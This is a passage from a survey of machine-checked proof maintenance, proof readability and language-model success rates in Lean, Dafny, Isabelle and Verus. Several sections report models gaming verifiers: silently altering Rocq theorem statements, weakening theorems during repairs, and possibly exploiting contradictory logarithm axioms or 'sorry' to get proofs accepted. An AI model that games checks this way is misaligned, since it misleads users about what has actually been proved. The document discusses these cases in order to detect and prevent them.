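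Lu and colleagues also took 194 long, machine-written proofs of miniF2F problems that Lean 4.19.0 accepted and ran them unchanged on later versions. Version 4.22.0 accepted 187 and version 4.26.0 accepted 141. Version 4.29.0, ten minor versions after the original, accepted 140, so 28% of the proofs failed.

Shortening the proofs helped, since 166 of the versions that Lean Refactor shortened still passed on Lean 4.29.0. But on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the original proofs still passed more often than the shortened ones. This may be because shorter proofs rely more on powerful tactics whose behaviour can change.

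The 28% loss in Lean is much larger than the 2% loss in Dafny, but the figures measure different things. In the Lean test, the prover and its library changed together, while in the Dafny test only the solver changed and the translated queries stayed fixed. A miniF2F proof may also contain many more steps than a typical Dafny query requires. Even so, there is little sign that interactive proofs are more likely than auto-active ones to still check after an update.

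### Who repairs the large libraries

By Baanen and colleagues' count, Mathlib had 1.9 million lines in 2025 and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs had 4.8 million. Anyone who changes one area of Mathlib has to deal with the effects on all the others, but projects outside Mathlib have to keep up with its changes themselves.

Every Isabelle release has a matching release of the Archive of Formal Proofs in which all the articles work. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) describes this as a burden on Isabelle's developers, but also a useful test of how their changes affect users. The developers usually repair the articles themselves, including ones they didn't write. Isabelle's structured proof style helps by confining the damage to a small part of a proof, and Sledgehammer can often find a replacement for a broken step, even in a proof the developers don't know. They also need quick builds to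 see what a change has broken. *Isabelle technology for the Archive of Formal Proofs with application to MMT* (Wenzel, 2019) reports that a first test on the main libraries alone takes 7.5 or 12 minutes.

Rocq's arrangements for updating proofs are looser. *Reliably Reproducing Machine-Checked Proofs with the Coq Platform* (2022) describes a collection of libraries and tools. Each release supports several versions of the prover. Rocq's developers normally update only the projects in their own automatic test suite, which omits part of the collection. Research code can go into a separate package archive, whose maintainers do little to update it. An old Rocq development is therefore more likely to need an old version of Rocq.

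The most detailed upgrade figures come from an archive that AI agents maintain. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes 211 Lean projects, with 3.2 million lines in total, that all use the same version of Lean and Mathlib. Ilin introduced the archive himself, and the paper discloses that AI wrote nearly all of the text beyond a single page. At each upgrade, this many projects failed to compile before repairs:

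| Upgrade of Lean | Projects tested | Projects that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 | 75% |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 | 64% |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 | 70% |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 | 13% |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 | 2% |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 | 51% |

A project counts as failed if it has a single error, and the average project has about 15,000 lines, so the share of proofs that broke was probably far smaller than the share of projects that failed. The failure rates also vary too much for a maintainer to predict from the version number how much repair work an upgrade will require. The last upgrade only replaced a release candidate (marked "rc") with the finished release, yet it broke half the projects.

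### Checking old proofs with old software

A team that only needs to confirm an old result can avoid repairing the proof by pinning, which means recording the exact version of every tool and library. Anyone can then install those versions and rerun the proof. This works for both auto-active and interactive proofs. For solver-backed proofs, pinning a resource limit as well is safer than relying on a time limit.

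Pinning makes a proof hard to reuse in new work, because a Lean project can't import both an old and a new Mathlib. A pinned prover also keeps its old bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a serious one in Lean 4.9.0 that involves `apply?`, a tactic that searches for a useful lemma. If a proof combined `apply?` with a particular kind of type error, Lean dropped the theorem before the kernel had checked it and didn't print the usual warning about an incomplete proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised model, produced such "proofs" on PutnamBench. Anyone who re-checks them with Lean 4.9.0 will again see no warning.

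Lean and Rocq users can also preserve a proof by storing its finished proof term. A checker that reads an exported term doesn't run `simp` or search the current library for lemmas, so changes to `simp` or the library can't affect the check. The term stays checkable as long as someone keeps a checker for the same logic and the definitions and lemmas the term depends on. But it still proves a theorem about the old definitions, so it doesn't bring a project up to date. Isabelle's kernel checks inferences as they happen and by default keeps no complete term, so rerunning the proof text matters more there.

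A Dafny file contains the annotations but not the proof that Z3 found, so Z3 has to search for the proof again at each check. A verifier could in principle store the solver's proof and check that instead. Shah and colleagues checked every proof that Sundance produced in their evaluation, and all passed except one, whose check timed out. Program verifiers don't yet check solver proofs, so keeping the old solver is the practical option.

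### Repairs by models

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes the repair of a solver-backed proof. It is a vendor's account, since Quentin Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops the tools for SPARK, an auto-active language based on Ada. Seven years earlier, Ochem had proved some code for copying memory safely. The code was still correct, but the proof no longer checked with the latest prover. He estimated that the repair would take several days and kept putting it off.

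Ochem then gave an AI agent the code, the tools and his original blog post about the proof. With a few high-level hints, it finished the repair in about an hour, mostly spent running the prover. When he asked it to make the proof easier to check, it reduced the time limit from 600 to 120 seconds. This is a single success on code that already contained detailed specifications and assertions. Ochem doesn't report how many checks had failed, and nobody did the same repair by hand for comparison.

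An agent that repairs an old proof has an advantage over one that writes a new proof, because the claim is already known to be true unless the old prover was unsound or the update changed what the program or its specification means. If the claim is true, then a timeout means that the solver needs a hint or has too many facts to search.

Lean Pool provides evidence on a larger scale. After an upgrade, its workflow assigns each failing project to a repair agent and then builds all the repaired projects together. After the last upgrade, the first repairs left shared interfaces unfinished, and the archive passed its full build only after further work on them. Ilin doesn't compare the agents with human maintainers.

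Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) studied a related kind of repair in *Fix, Not Just Resample*. They gave a model Lean's error message whenever Lean rejected a tactic during a proof search. The first repair attempt produced 84% to 96% of the total gain, almost all of it from fixing shallow failures to execute a tactic. Fixing structural errors, such as type mismatches, contributed little. The failure caused by a renamed lemma is probably shallow, while one caused by a changed definition often is not.

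*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) examined Lean proofs that broke after changes to the program, not the prover. Many of the structural failures took little effort to repair with three fixed edits to the way a proof unfolds or simplifies definitions, which an ordinary script can make without a model. According to the paper, the experiment covers only failures that fit these edits and doesn't estimate maintenance effort in general.

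Models do worse when the argument itself has to change. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) reports on using OpenAI's Codex to finish proofs about a garbage collector. Codex was good at supplying the many small lemmas that an invariant required, but less effective when the proof needed a new structure.

### Costs that remain when repairs are cheap

Breakage may matter less if an agent can do several days' work in an hour, and the computing time looks manageable. Suppose an upgrade breaks 1% of a project's 10,000 queries, and an agent needs ten one-minute solver runs to repair each one. The repairs would take about 17 hours of solver time, which the team can spread over many processors. Ilin measured similarly modest requirements for Lean Pool, where a complete build at one point in its history took about 27 minutes and 20 gigabytes of memory. But each upgrade requires more computing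 time, and the team has to re-check the whole project just to find out what broke.

Delay is harder to avoid. The team can't adopt the new version, including its bug fixes, until the repairs are complete. A library also has to work on the new version before the projects that import it can finish moving, even though agents can repair separate projects in parallel.

Someone must also check that the agent's repair hasn't changed what the proof establishes. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) lists changes that make a broken project compile but defeat its purpose, such as weakening a theorem, adding a convenient assumption or changing a definition. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a model that silently altered Rocq statements to make them easier to prove. The kernel can't catch this, because the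 proof of the altered statement is valid.

Software can do part of the audit. *CAPRI* (2026), a repair system for Isabelle, uses a contract that specifies which text the model may edit. A separate program enforces the contract and can reject a repair even if it builds. The benchmark has only twelve tasks, but the rule is simple and would also suit Lean, where the theorem statement is separate from its proof. In Dafny, a checker would have to distinguish the specification and code from the surrounding annotations, and reject any new `assume` statement.

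If a theorem's statement and all the definitions behind it are unchanged, nobody needs to read the repaired proof to know that the theorem still holds. But an update may change those definitions. For example, a theorem that a function returns a sorted list can keep the same wording while the library changes what "sorted" means for lists with repeated elements. A contract that protects only the project's own files would not cover this change, so the audit must also compare the old and new library definitions that the theorem uses.

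## How readable the resulting proofs are

Whether a proof is readable enough depends on why someone is reading it. Someone auditing a repaired proof needs to read only the theorem and the definitions behind it, because the checker verifies the proof itself. Someone who wants to know why the theorem holds must also follow the proof, and someone maintaining the proof must be able to find the line to change when it fails.

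### One fact, four proofs

The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The usual proof uses induction. The *n*th odd number is 2*n* − 1, and adding it to (*n* − 1)² gives *n*².

In Dafny, the proof can take the form of a calculation:

```dafny
function OddSum(n: nat): nat {
  if n == 0 then 0 else OddSum(n - 1) + (2 * n - 1)
}

lemma OddSumIsSquare(n: nat)
  ensures OddSum(n) == n * n
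{
  if n > 0 {
    calc {
      OddSum(n);
      OddSum(n - 1) + (2 * n - 1);
      { OddSumIsSquare(n - 1); }
      (n - 1) * (n - 1) + (2 * n - 1);
      n * n;
    }
  }
}
```

Each expression in the `calc` block equals the next. The lemma call in braces supplies the induction hypothesis.

A short Lean proof, using the `ring` tactic from Mathlib, looks like this:

```lean
def oddSum : Nat → Nat
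  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => oddSum n + (2 * n + 1)

theorem oddSum_eq (n : Nat) : oddSum n = n * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [oddSum, ih]
    ring
```

A Lean author can also write out the intermediate claims, by replacing the last two lines with a calculation:

```lean
    calc
      oddSum (k + 1) = oddSum k + (2 * k + 1) := rfl
      _ = k * k + (2 * k + 1)                 := by rw [ih]
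      _ = (k + 1) * (k + 1)                   := by ring
```

The fourth version is in Isar, Isabelle's structured proof style:

```isabelle
fun odd_sum :: "nat ⇒ nat" where
  "odd_sum 0 = 0"
| "odd_sum (Suc n) = odd_sum n + (2 * n + 1)"
```

lemma odd_sum_eq: "odd_sum n = n * n"
proof (induction n)
  case 0
  show ?case by simp
next
  case (Suc k)
  have "odd_sum (Suc k) = odd_sum k + (2 * k + 1)" by simp
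  also have "... = k * k + (2 * k + 1)" using Suc.IH by simp
  also have "... = Suc k * Suc k" by (simp add: algebra_simps)
  finally show ?case .
qed
```

Here `Suc k` means *k* + 1, and the three dots stand for the right-hand side of the previous line.

### What each proof leaves out

The specification is about equally easy to read in all four. It consists of one equation and a short recursive definition.

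The Dafny calculation shows each step but gives a reason for only one, the step with the lemma call. The reader has to work out that the first step unfolds the definition and the last is algebra. The structured Lean proof labels the first step `rfl`, meaning the two sides are equal by definition, and the last `ring`. The tactics `ring` and `simp` still don't show how they reach their results. A Lean user who doubts a step can inspect the proof term behind it, though these terms are usually hard to read. Bakšys and colleagues point out that Dafny has no explicit proof object to inspect.

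The short Lean script does not show what it is proving at each point. Its last line closes the goal `k * k + (2 * k + 1) = (k + 1) * (k + 1)`, which appears nowhere in the file. In an editor, a reader can see the goal by placing the cursor on the line, but someone reviewing fifty such lines in a web browser or on paper has to work out each goal mentally.

The style of a proof affects its readability at least as much as its language does. The structured Lean proof resembles the Dafny calculation and the Isar proof more than it resembles the short Lean script. A Dafny proof can also be less informative than that script, because Dafny tries simple inductions automatically and would probably accept the lemma with an empty body.

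Bakšys and colleagues describe their Dafny proofs as often much shorter and more readable than those of the leading Lean systems, a claim that is hard to accept as it stands. Their Dafny proof of the 1959 Olympiad problem was shorter because it was an empty pair of braces, from which a reader would learn nothing. A patient reader could recover Euclid's algorithm from the long Lean proof. Tools that delete every annotation Dafny doesn't need, as in the study of 110 programs, shorten proofs in the same way, and would probably delete the whole odd-number calculation.

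Four proofs of an easy fact are only examples. Measuring readability properly would mean giving people proofs of the same theorems in several styles and testing whether they could explain the argument or find a planted mistake.

### Finding the line to change

Suppose a programmer changes the function to add up the even numbers 2, 4, 6 and so on, but forgets to change the theorem. The Dafny calculation, the Lean calculation and the Isar proof all fail at their first step, which uses the definition. In the short Lean script, the rewriting still works and `ring` fails on a false polynomial equation, so the reader has to work backwards to the cause. The Dafny lemma with an empty body fails with a message that the postcondition might not hold.

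Now suppose the programmer also corrects the theorem, so that the sum is *n*(*n* + 1). The short Lean script passes unchanged, because it never mentions *n*² or 2*k* + 1. The programmer has to rewrite most of the calculation in the other three. Written-out claims help when something breaks by accident, but they also give the programmer more text to update after a deliberate change to the theorem.

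### The case for leaving proofs unread

A sound checker accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms. The theorem's meaning depends on its statement and those definitions, not on the proof. A badly written proof therefore gives the user the same guarantee as a well-written one, and people should spend their limited time on the specification. This argument is appealing when models write the proofs, since they can write them much faster than people can read them.

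The most extreme test of this argument so far began on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. He published a short note and a Lean library of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, but no conventional proof.

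The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement of "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed it. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints the statement, which gives four grounds:

1. The Lean version of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
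2. The library compiles, as dozens of people had confirmed.
3. The library proves exactly that version. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem.
4. Several checkers accept the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

None of these grounds requires anyone to have read the proof. If nobody has read it, using several checkers matters more than usual, because no human reader could have noticed that the proof exploits a fault in one of them. Lean has had bugs, but a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another written in a different programming language, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

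Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that every file compiled and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that these theorems depend on.

The Riemann Hypothesis suits the argument unusually well because its statement is short and famous, and specialists had examined the Lean version before anyone had a proof. Specifications for new software rarely get such scrutiny. In the RISC-V project, for example, the agent itself chose the properties it then proved.

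### Learning from a proof nobody has read

Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why a result is true as well as establish that it is. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?", and that Alpöge's release doesn't answer it at all.

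The objection has less force when an explanation already exists. In August 2026, Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so nobody needed to read the Lean version to learn why it is true. Anthropic (2026) counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines in the Lean proof, including about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

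The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis existed only as Lean code, which was hard to read. Only one of its files contained comments, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The final argument took up 6.6% of the proof, and the rest built the mathematical tools it needed. A volunteer project tried to shrink the library by deleting unused code, but it could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge had put the written proof at over 250,000 pages and later called that figure a joke, though he admitted that the code contained much that was unnecessary.

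On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a rewrite, again by Claude. They unfolded the definitions until the proof was one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications across the old file boundaries, and then reorganized it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The edition written to be compact has about 76,000 lines of code, and the one written to be readable has about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accepted it.

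The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, which is another reason not to treat a short proof as a readable one. Its documentation needs some caution because Claude wrote the explanations as well as the code, and no mathematician had read the whole proof at the time of release. Lean ignores comments, so it doesn't report an error when a correct lemma has a mistaken explanation. A claim written into a `calc` block is more trustworthy because Lean checks it.

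Several people are trying to turn the code into ordinary mathematics. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 22 November version reduces the Riemann Hypothesis to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two other AI-assisted accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, neither of which has had a complete independent human review.

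Others have started to build on the proof before that work is finished. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. The new Lean code compiles but assumes three results from the literature as axioms, and someone still has to check that these axioms match the published theorems. If they match, a partial understanding of the proof, or a model's help, was enough to extend the result within nine days.

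In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Johan Commelin led a team that used the interactive prover Lean to check a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, who had lingering doubts about it. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". According to Lean FRO (2026), the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Proof states make this possible because they let a person work on one gap at a time.

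Large Lean projects often add a blueprint, a map of the formal statements and how they depend on one another. In one such project, software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteered to prove individual statements, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A similar map would suit a large Dafny proof, since each lemma already has its own specification.

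Some theorems may have no proof that people can understand. Before Alpöge's announcement, Bachman imagined in *The Leiden Declaration* that the shortest proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might be 10 billion lines long. The compact edition rules that out for this theorem, at least if one takes Mathlib as given, but proofs of other theorems may not shrink as much.

### Who has to be able to maintain it

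A proof that nobody understands is harder to change, as the failed attempt to trim the library showed. It can also take a lot of computing time to re-check after each Lean upgrade. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, while an ordinary 12-core machine with a compiled copy of Mathlib builds the rewrite in one to two hours.

But the rewrite appeared only five days after the original, and Claude wrote all of it. Maintaining a proof therefore still seems to require a reader, though not necessarily a human one. This weakens the objection for teams that can afford a strong model, but it doesn't help a maintainer who has to judge whether the model's new definitions still describe the right problem.

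### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

A valid proof can be worthless because a definition in the theorem is wrong. González (2025) announced in the forum post *MENTA v6* a Lean proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, "verified without sorry" (`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof). Five minutes later, another forum member quoted a comment in the code that marked its zeta function as a stub. A theorem about a stub doesn't establish anything about the real zeta function. The checker accepted the proof because the fault was in what the theorem meant.

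Contradictory assumptions are worse, because every statement follows from them. The paper on miniF2F-Dafny prints an example, apparently by accident. The benchmark doesn't construct the logarithm but describes it by axioms, three of which say the following about `l`, the logarithm of a real number `x`:

```
x > 1        if and only if  l > 0
0 < x < 1    if and only if  l < 0
x = 1        if and only if  l = 0
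```

These are fine for positive numbers. But when `x` is −1, all three left-hand sides are false, so `l` cannot be positive, negative or zero, which is impossible for a real number. The printed definition has no precondition excluding this case. Unless the actual file has one, a proof that mentions `log(-1.0)` should be able to establish any statement, including 1 = 2.

Bakšys and colleagues say that people reviewed the translation and cross-checked the supporting definitions, and they describe themselves as "cautiously confident" in the axioms. They also proved many of the library's lemmas from these definitions, but these proofs can't reveal a contradiction, because contradictory axioms make lemmas easier to prove. A model has little reason to mention the logarithm of a negative number in an honest proof, but a model rewarded only for the verifier's acceptance might do so to get a proof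 accepted.

Mathlib avoids this danger by constructing the logarithm instead of assuming its properties. Its definition also covers negative numbers and makes the logarithm of −1 equal to 0, which may surprise a reader but causes no contradiction. Lean can also list every axiom a theorem depends on, which is how Rubinstein could rule out hidden assumptions in 17 million lines without reading them.

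Reading a proof sometimes reveals that the theorem's conditions contradict each other. Suppose a theorem about sorting mistakenly requires both `x < y` and `y < x`. A step-by-step Lean proof has to derive a contradiction from these conditions, and a reader may notice that it never mentions sorting. A proof that uses a single automated Lean tactic can hide this. In Dafny, the lemma passes with an empty body, as an easy lemma with consistent conditions would, so a reviewer can't see the problem from the proof. Dafny has an option that warns when a proof relies on contradictory assumptions, and it is worth turning on for proofs written by a model.

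## Success rates of current models in each language

A success rate is the share of answers that a checker accepts, so it depends on the specifications as well as on the model and the language. A weak or contradictory specification raises the rate. Most published comparisons of proof languages have this problem to some degree.

### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues published the largest comparison in September 2025. They collected 12,504 specifications (3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean). The tasks came from older verification benchmarks, collections of Python programming problems, and the documentation of numerical libraries. Language models translated many of them from one proof language to another. The team then removed specifications that failed to compile or had other faults, which left 10,868.

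The remaining Lean tasks include 4,006 from the FVAPPS collection. The main results exclude these tasks because their specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. Without them, the three sets are similar in size, with 2,361 tasks in Lean, about 2,170 in Verus and about 2,330 in Dafny.

Nine general-purpose models were each given the specification for every task and had to write both the program and the proof. They had five attempts per task, or ten on a difficult set about arithmetic with very large numbers, and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

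| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one of the nine models | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The usually quoted figures, 82%, 44% and 27%, are pooled results from nine models with five attempts each. A task can therefore get up to 45 attempts, while a team using one model in the same setup would get at most five. The languages rank in the same order for single models, but Dafny's lead over Lean is relatively larger, at almost four to one instead of three to one.

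The researchers checked five randomly chosen successful answers for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. If this small sample is typical, about a quarter of the reported successes were on tasks that differed from the intended ones. Verus had many weak specifications caused by faulty translation, so its score may be too high. But faulty translation can also make a task harder or impossible, and reading only the successes wouldn't reveal that.

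### Why unaligned tasks mislead

Suppose a Dafny task asks for a function that returns a sorted list, while the Lean version also requires the list to contain the same elements as the input. A model that always returns an empty list solves only the Dafny task, so it will score higher in Dafny even if the two languages are equally easy to use. Zhao and colleagues compare this to giving one student an easy exam and another a hard one.

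The pooled results for each source of tasks suggest how much the choice of tasks matters:

| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy documentation, simple set | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| NumPy documentation, Hoare triples | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| DafnyBench | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| HumanEval | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| Verina | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| BigNum (very large numbers) | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
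| VerifiedCogen | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| APPS | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |

Models have their highest success rates in Dafny on every source. Verus is clearly ahead of Lean on four sources, Lean is ahead on two, and they are almost tied on the remaining two.

Much of the gap between Lean and Verus comes from the second NumPy set, which makes up a quarter of the Lean tasks. Its Lean specifications are Hoare triples, which combine a precondition, a program and a postcondition, and they rely on a Lean feature that was new at the time. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did badly on the set because they had seen little of this feature. Without the set, the pooled rates are about 40% in Verus and 33% in Lean, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 7.

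Even tasks from the same source can differ between languages. The Lean tasks in the HumanEval row come from CLEVER, a separate Lean benchmark whose specifications were not designed to match the Dafny ones. The 85-point gap in that row therefore reflects differences in both language and specifications.

### AlgoVeri's 77 matched problems

Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri to remove this second difference. Its 77 problems cover textbook algorithms and data structures, including heaps, red-black trees, sorting, shortest paths and Gaussian elimination. Experts in formal methods wrote the specifications so that the preconditions, postconditions and helper definitions mean the same in Dafny, Verus and Lean. For some of the hardest problems, they proved in Lean that each clause of the specification can be satisfied and that leaving any clause out would admit unwanted programs.

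Specifications with the same meaning can still be less convenient in one language than in another. To keep the three versions parallel, the researchers avoided recursive definitions in some specifications, although Lean proofs are often most natural with recursion. They acknowledge that this can produce unidiomatic Lean specifications, so the benchmark may be slightly unfair to Lean.

Each model received a description of the algorithm and its specification, and wrote the program and proof. Most models could then revise their answer up to 15 times, seeing the checker's errors each time, but GPT-5.3 Codex had only eight rounds of revision.

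An answer counted as a full success only if the checker accepted it and a separate language model judged that it implemented the algorithm described. The language model's review is meant to catch answers that bypass the proof, for example with a contradictory `assume` in Dafny or a `sorry` in Lean. It is also meant to catch answers that verify something simpler, such as union-find (a data structure that keeps track of groups) without the path compression that makes it fast.

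In the table, the number before each arrow is the percentage that the checker accepted, and the number after it is the percentage that also passed the filter. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8 → 40.3 | 26.0 → 24.7 | 9.1 → 7.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4 → 42.9 | 14.3 → 11.7 | 23.4 → 11.7 |
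| GPT-OSS-120B, 15 rounds | 21.0 → 13.5 | 7.7 → 7.0 | 12.6 → 7.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 44.2 → 28.6 | 13.0 → 10.4 | 26.0 → 14.3 |

All seven models in the study had their highest success rates in Dafny, with one small exception. Devstral-2, another open-weight model, averaged 6.1% in Dafny and 7.3% in Verus on a single run after filtering. That difference is within the variation between runs, and with ten runs the model's success rate was higher in Dafny (18.2%) than in Verus (13.0%).

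The order of Verus and Lean is much less stable. Gemini-3 Flash solved three times as many problems in Verus as in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 18 in Lean and 11 in Verus before filtering, and nine in each after filtering. GPT-OSS-120B also tied after filtering on a single run, but did better in Lean with ten runs. So the vericoding benchmark's ranking of Verus above Lean doesn't hold for every model.

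The filter is a language model and can misjudge an answer, so its results need some caution. It also rejects both programs that some users would be happy to have verified, such as a union-find that is correct but slow because it lacks path compression, and proofs that rest on `sorry`, which are worthless to everyone.

### How much 77 problems can show

Differences of a few problems mean little in a benchmark of this size. After filtering, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 9 of the 77 problems in Lean (11.7%) and Gemini-3 Flash solved 6 (7.8%). The difference is 3.9 percentage points. Treating the results as two independent samples, its standard error is

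√(0.117 × 0.883 / 77 + 0.078 × 0.922 / 77) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so it runs from about −5.4 to 13.2 points. It includes zero, which means that the data are compatible with Gemini-3 Flash being the better of the two.

The samples aren't independent, because both models tried the same problems. A paired comparison uses only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. In the case most favourable to GPT-5.3 Codex, it solved all six problems that Gemini solved and three more. But if the models were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same model a quarter of the time. We therefore can't tell from the scores which model is better at Lean, even before we allow for their different numbers of repair rounds.

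Gemini-3 Flash solved 31 problems in Dafny and 6 in Lean, a difference of 32.5 percentage points (95% interval about 20 to 45). It solved 19 in Verus, and the interval for its lead over Lean there is also above zero, from about 5 to 28 points. That lead is probably real for this model, but the other models' results show that it isn't general.

### Which errors remain after repair

Zhao and colleagues also classified the errors that Gemini-3 Flash made in each repair round.

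In Dafny, once the model got past its early syntax and type errors, most of the remaining failures were conditions that the solver couldn't prove. The model's success rate nearly tripled between the first answer and the last round.

In Verus, where the code must also satisfy Rust's rules, syntax and type errors persisted. An answer that doesn't parse never reaches the solver, so it yields no feedback on the proof.

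In Lean, the model often cited lemmas or tactics that don't exist. When it found a real lemma, it frequently failed to apply it correctly. These error categories don't match exactly across languages. Zhao and colleagues count type mismatches in Lean as failed verification, because a Lean proof is itself a term whose type is the theorem.

More rounds of repair helped only the stronger model. GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds in every language. With the same total amount of generated text, it did about as well starting afresh each time as repairing its earlier answers.

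In all three languages, models did fairly well on sorting and basic data structures but solved few problems about graphs or balanced trees. Proofs about graphs and balanced trees have to track a property of the whole structure, such as which nodes a search has visited, and solver automation doesn't work out how to do this.

### Differences within the auto-active family

Scores in Verus are often closer to those in Lean than to those in Dafny, although Verus and Dafny both leave most of the proof to Z3. *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* (Shefer, Engel and colleagues, 2025), an older comparison, found a similar spread in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on HumanEval programs across the auto-active languages Dafny, Verus and Nagini (a verifier for a subset of Python).

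In the easiest of several tasks, the model received the program and its specification and only had to add the annotations. In the hardest, it received an English description and the function's signature and had to write everything else. A program counted as solved if any of five runs succeeded, with up to five repairs allowed in each run.

| Task | Dafny (132 programs) | Nagini (106) | Verus (55) |
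|---|---|---|---|
| Add the annotations | 86% | 66% | 45% |
| Write the program and annotations from a specification | 86% | 63% | 36% |
| Write everything from a description | 29% | 15% | 15% |

Having to write the program as well made no difference in Dafny and little in Nagini. Writing an adequate specification was much harder, at least by the study's strict test, which required the new specification to imply a reference version.

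The most common error also differed by language. In Dafny, it was a loop invariant that the loop didn't preserve. In Nagini, it was a timeout, with 468 cases. In Verus, it was a type error, with 192 cases. For example, the model passed a machine integer to a function that expected a mathematical integer, which is a separate type in Verus.

Shefer and colleagues had 132 programs in Dafny but only 55 in Verus, so the 41-point gap between the two languages on annotations may partly reflect the different sets of programs. Still, AlgoVeri later found a large gap between the same two languages on matched problems, which shows that a language's family is not the only thing that affects its score.

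### Rising scores on the same tasks

DafnyBench has the longest record of results for a single language. It contains 782 Dafny programs, many of them from GitHub, with the assertions and invariants removed. The model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the program. In June 2024, Claude 3 Opus had the best result, 68%. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89% in the re-evaluation by Bursuc and colleagues. Their abstract reports an improvement from 68% to 96%, but the 96% combines results from all the models, so the fair comparison is between 68% and 89%.

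Further gains have come from better use of feedback. The *AxDafny* system, running Gemini 3.1 Pro with up to 20 attempts per program, reached 92.7%, while the same model solved 68.5% with one attempt. Scores on this benchmark have little room left to improve, and Tan describes it as a test of localized repair that doesn't cover the proofs needed inside a large repository. Models may also have seen some of the original programs in training.

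Models still fail many Dafny tasks when they must also solve a competition problem. *AxDafny* introduced 250 such problems with Dafny specifications. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% on its first attempt, while the paper's full system solved 56.4% overall and 28% of the hard ones. The system verified solutions to 75 easy problems, but only 32 of these solutions passed the original tests after translation to Python. The other 43 exceeded the time or memory limits, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications didn't include speed requirements, and slow translated code contributed to the failures.

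Lean scores have risen more dramatically on tasks from the vericoding benchmark itself. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, selected 423 Lean tasks from the three sources with the most trustworthy specifications (BigNum, Verina and VerifiedCogen). The results for OpenAI's models were:

| Model and setup | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, in the original study | 22.5% |
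| GPT-5.4, original setup, without reasoning | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4, agent with up to 10 model calls | 60.3% |
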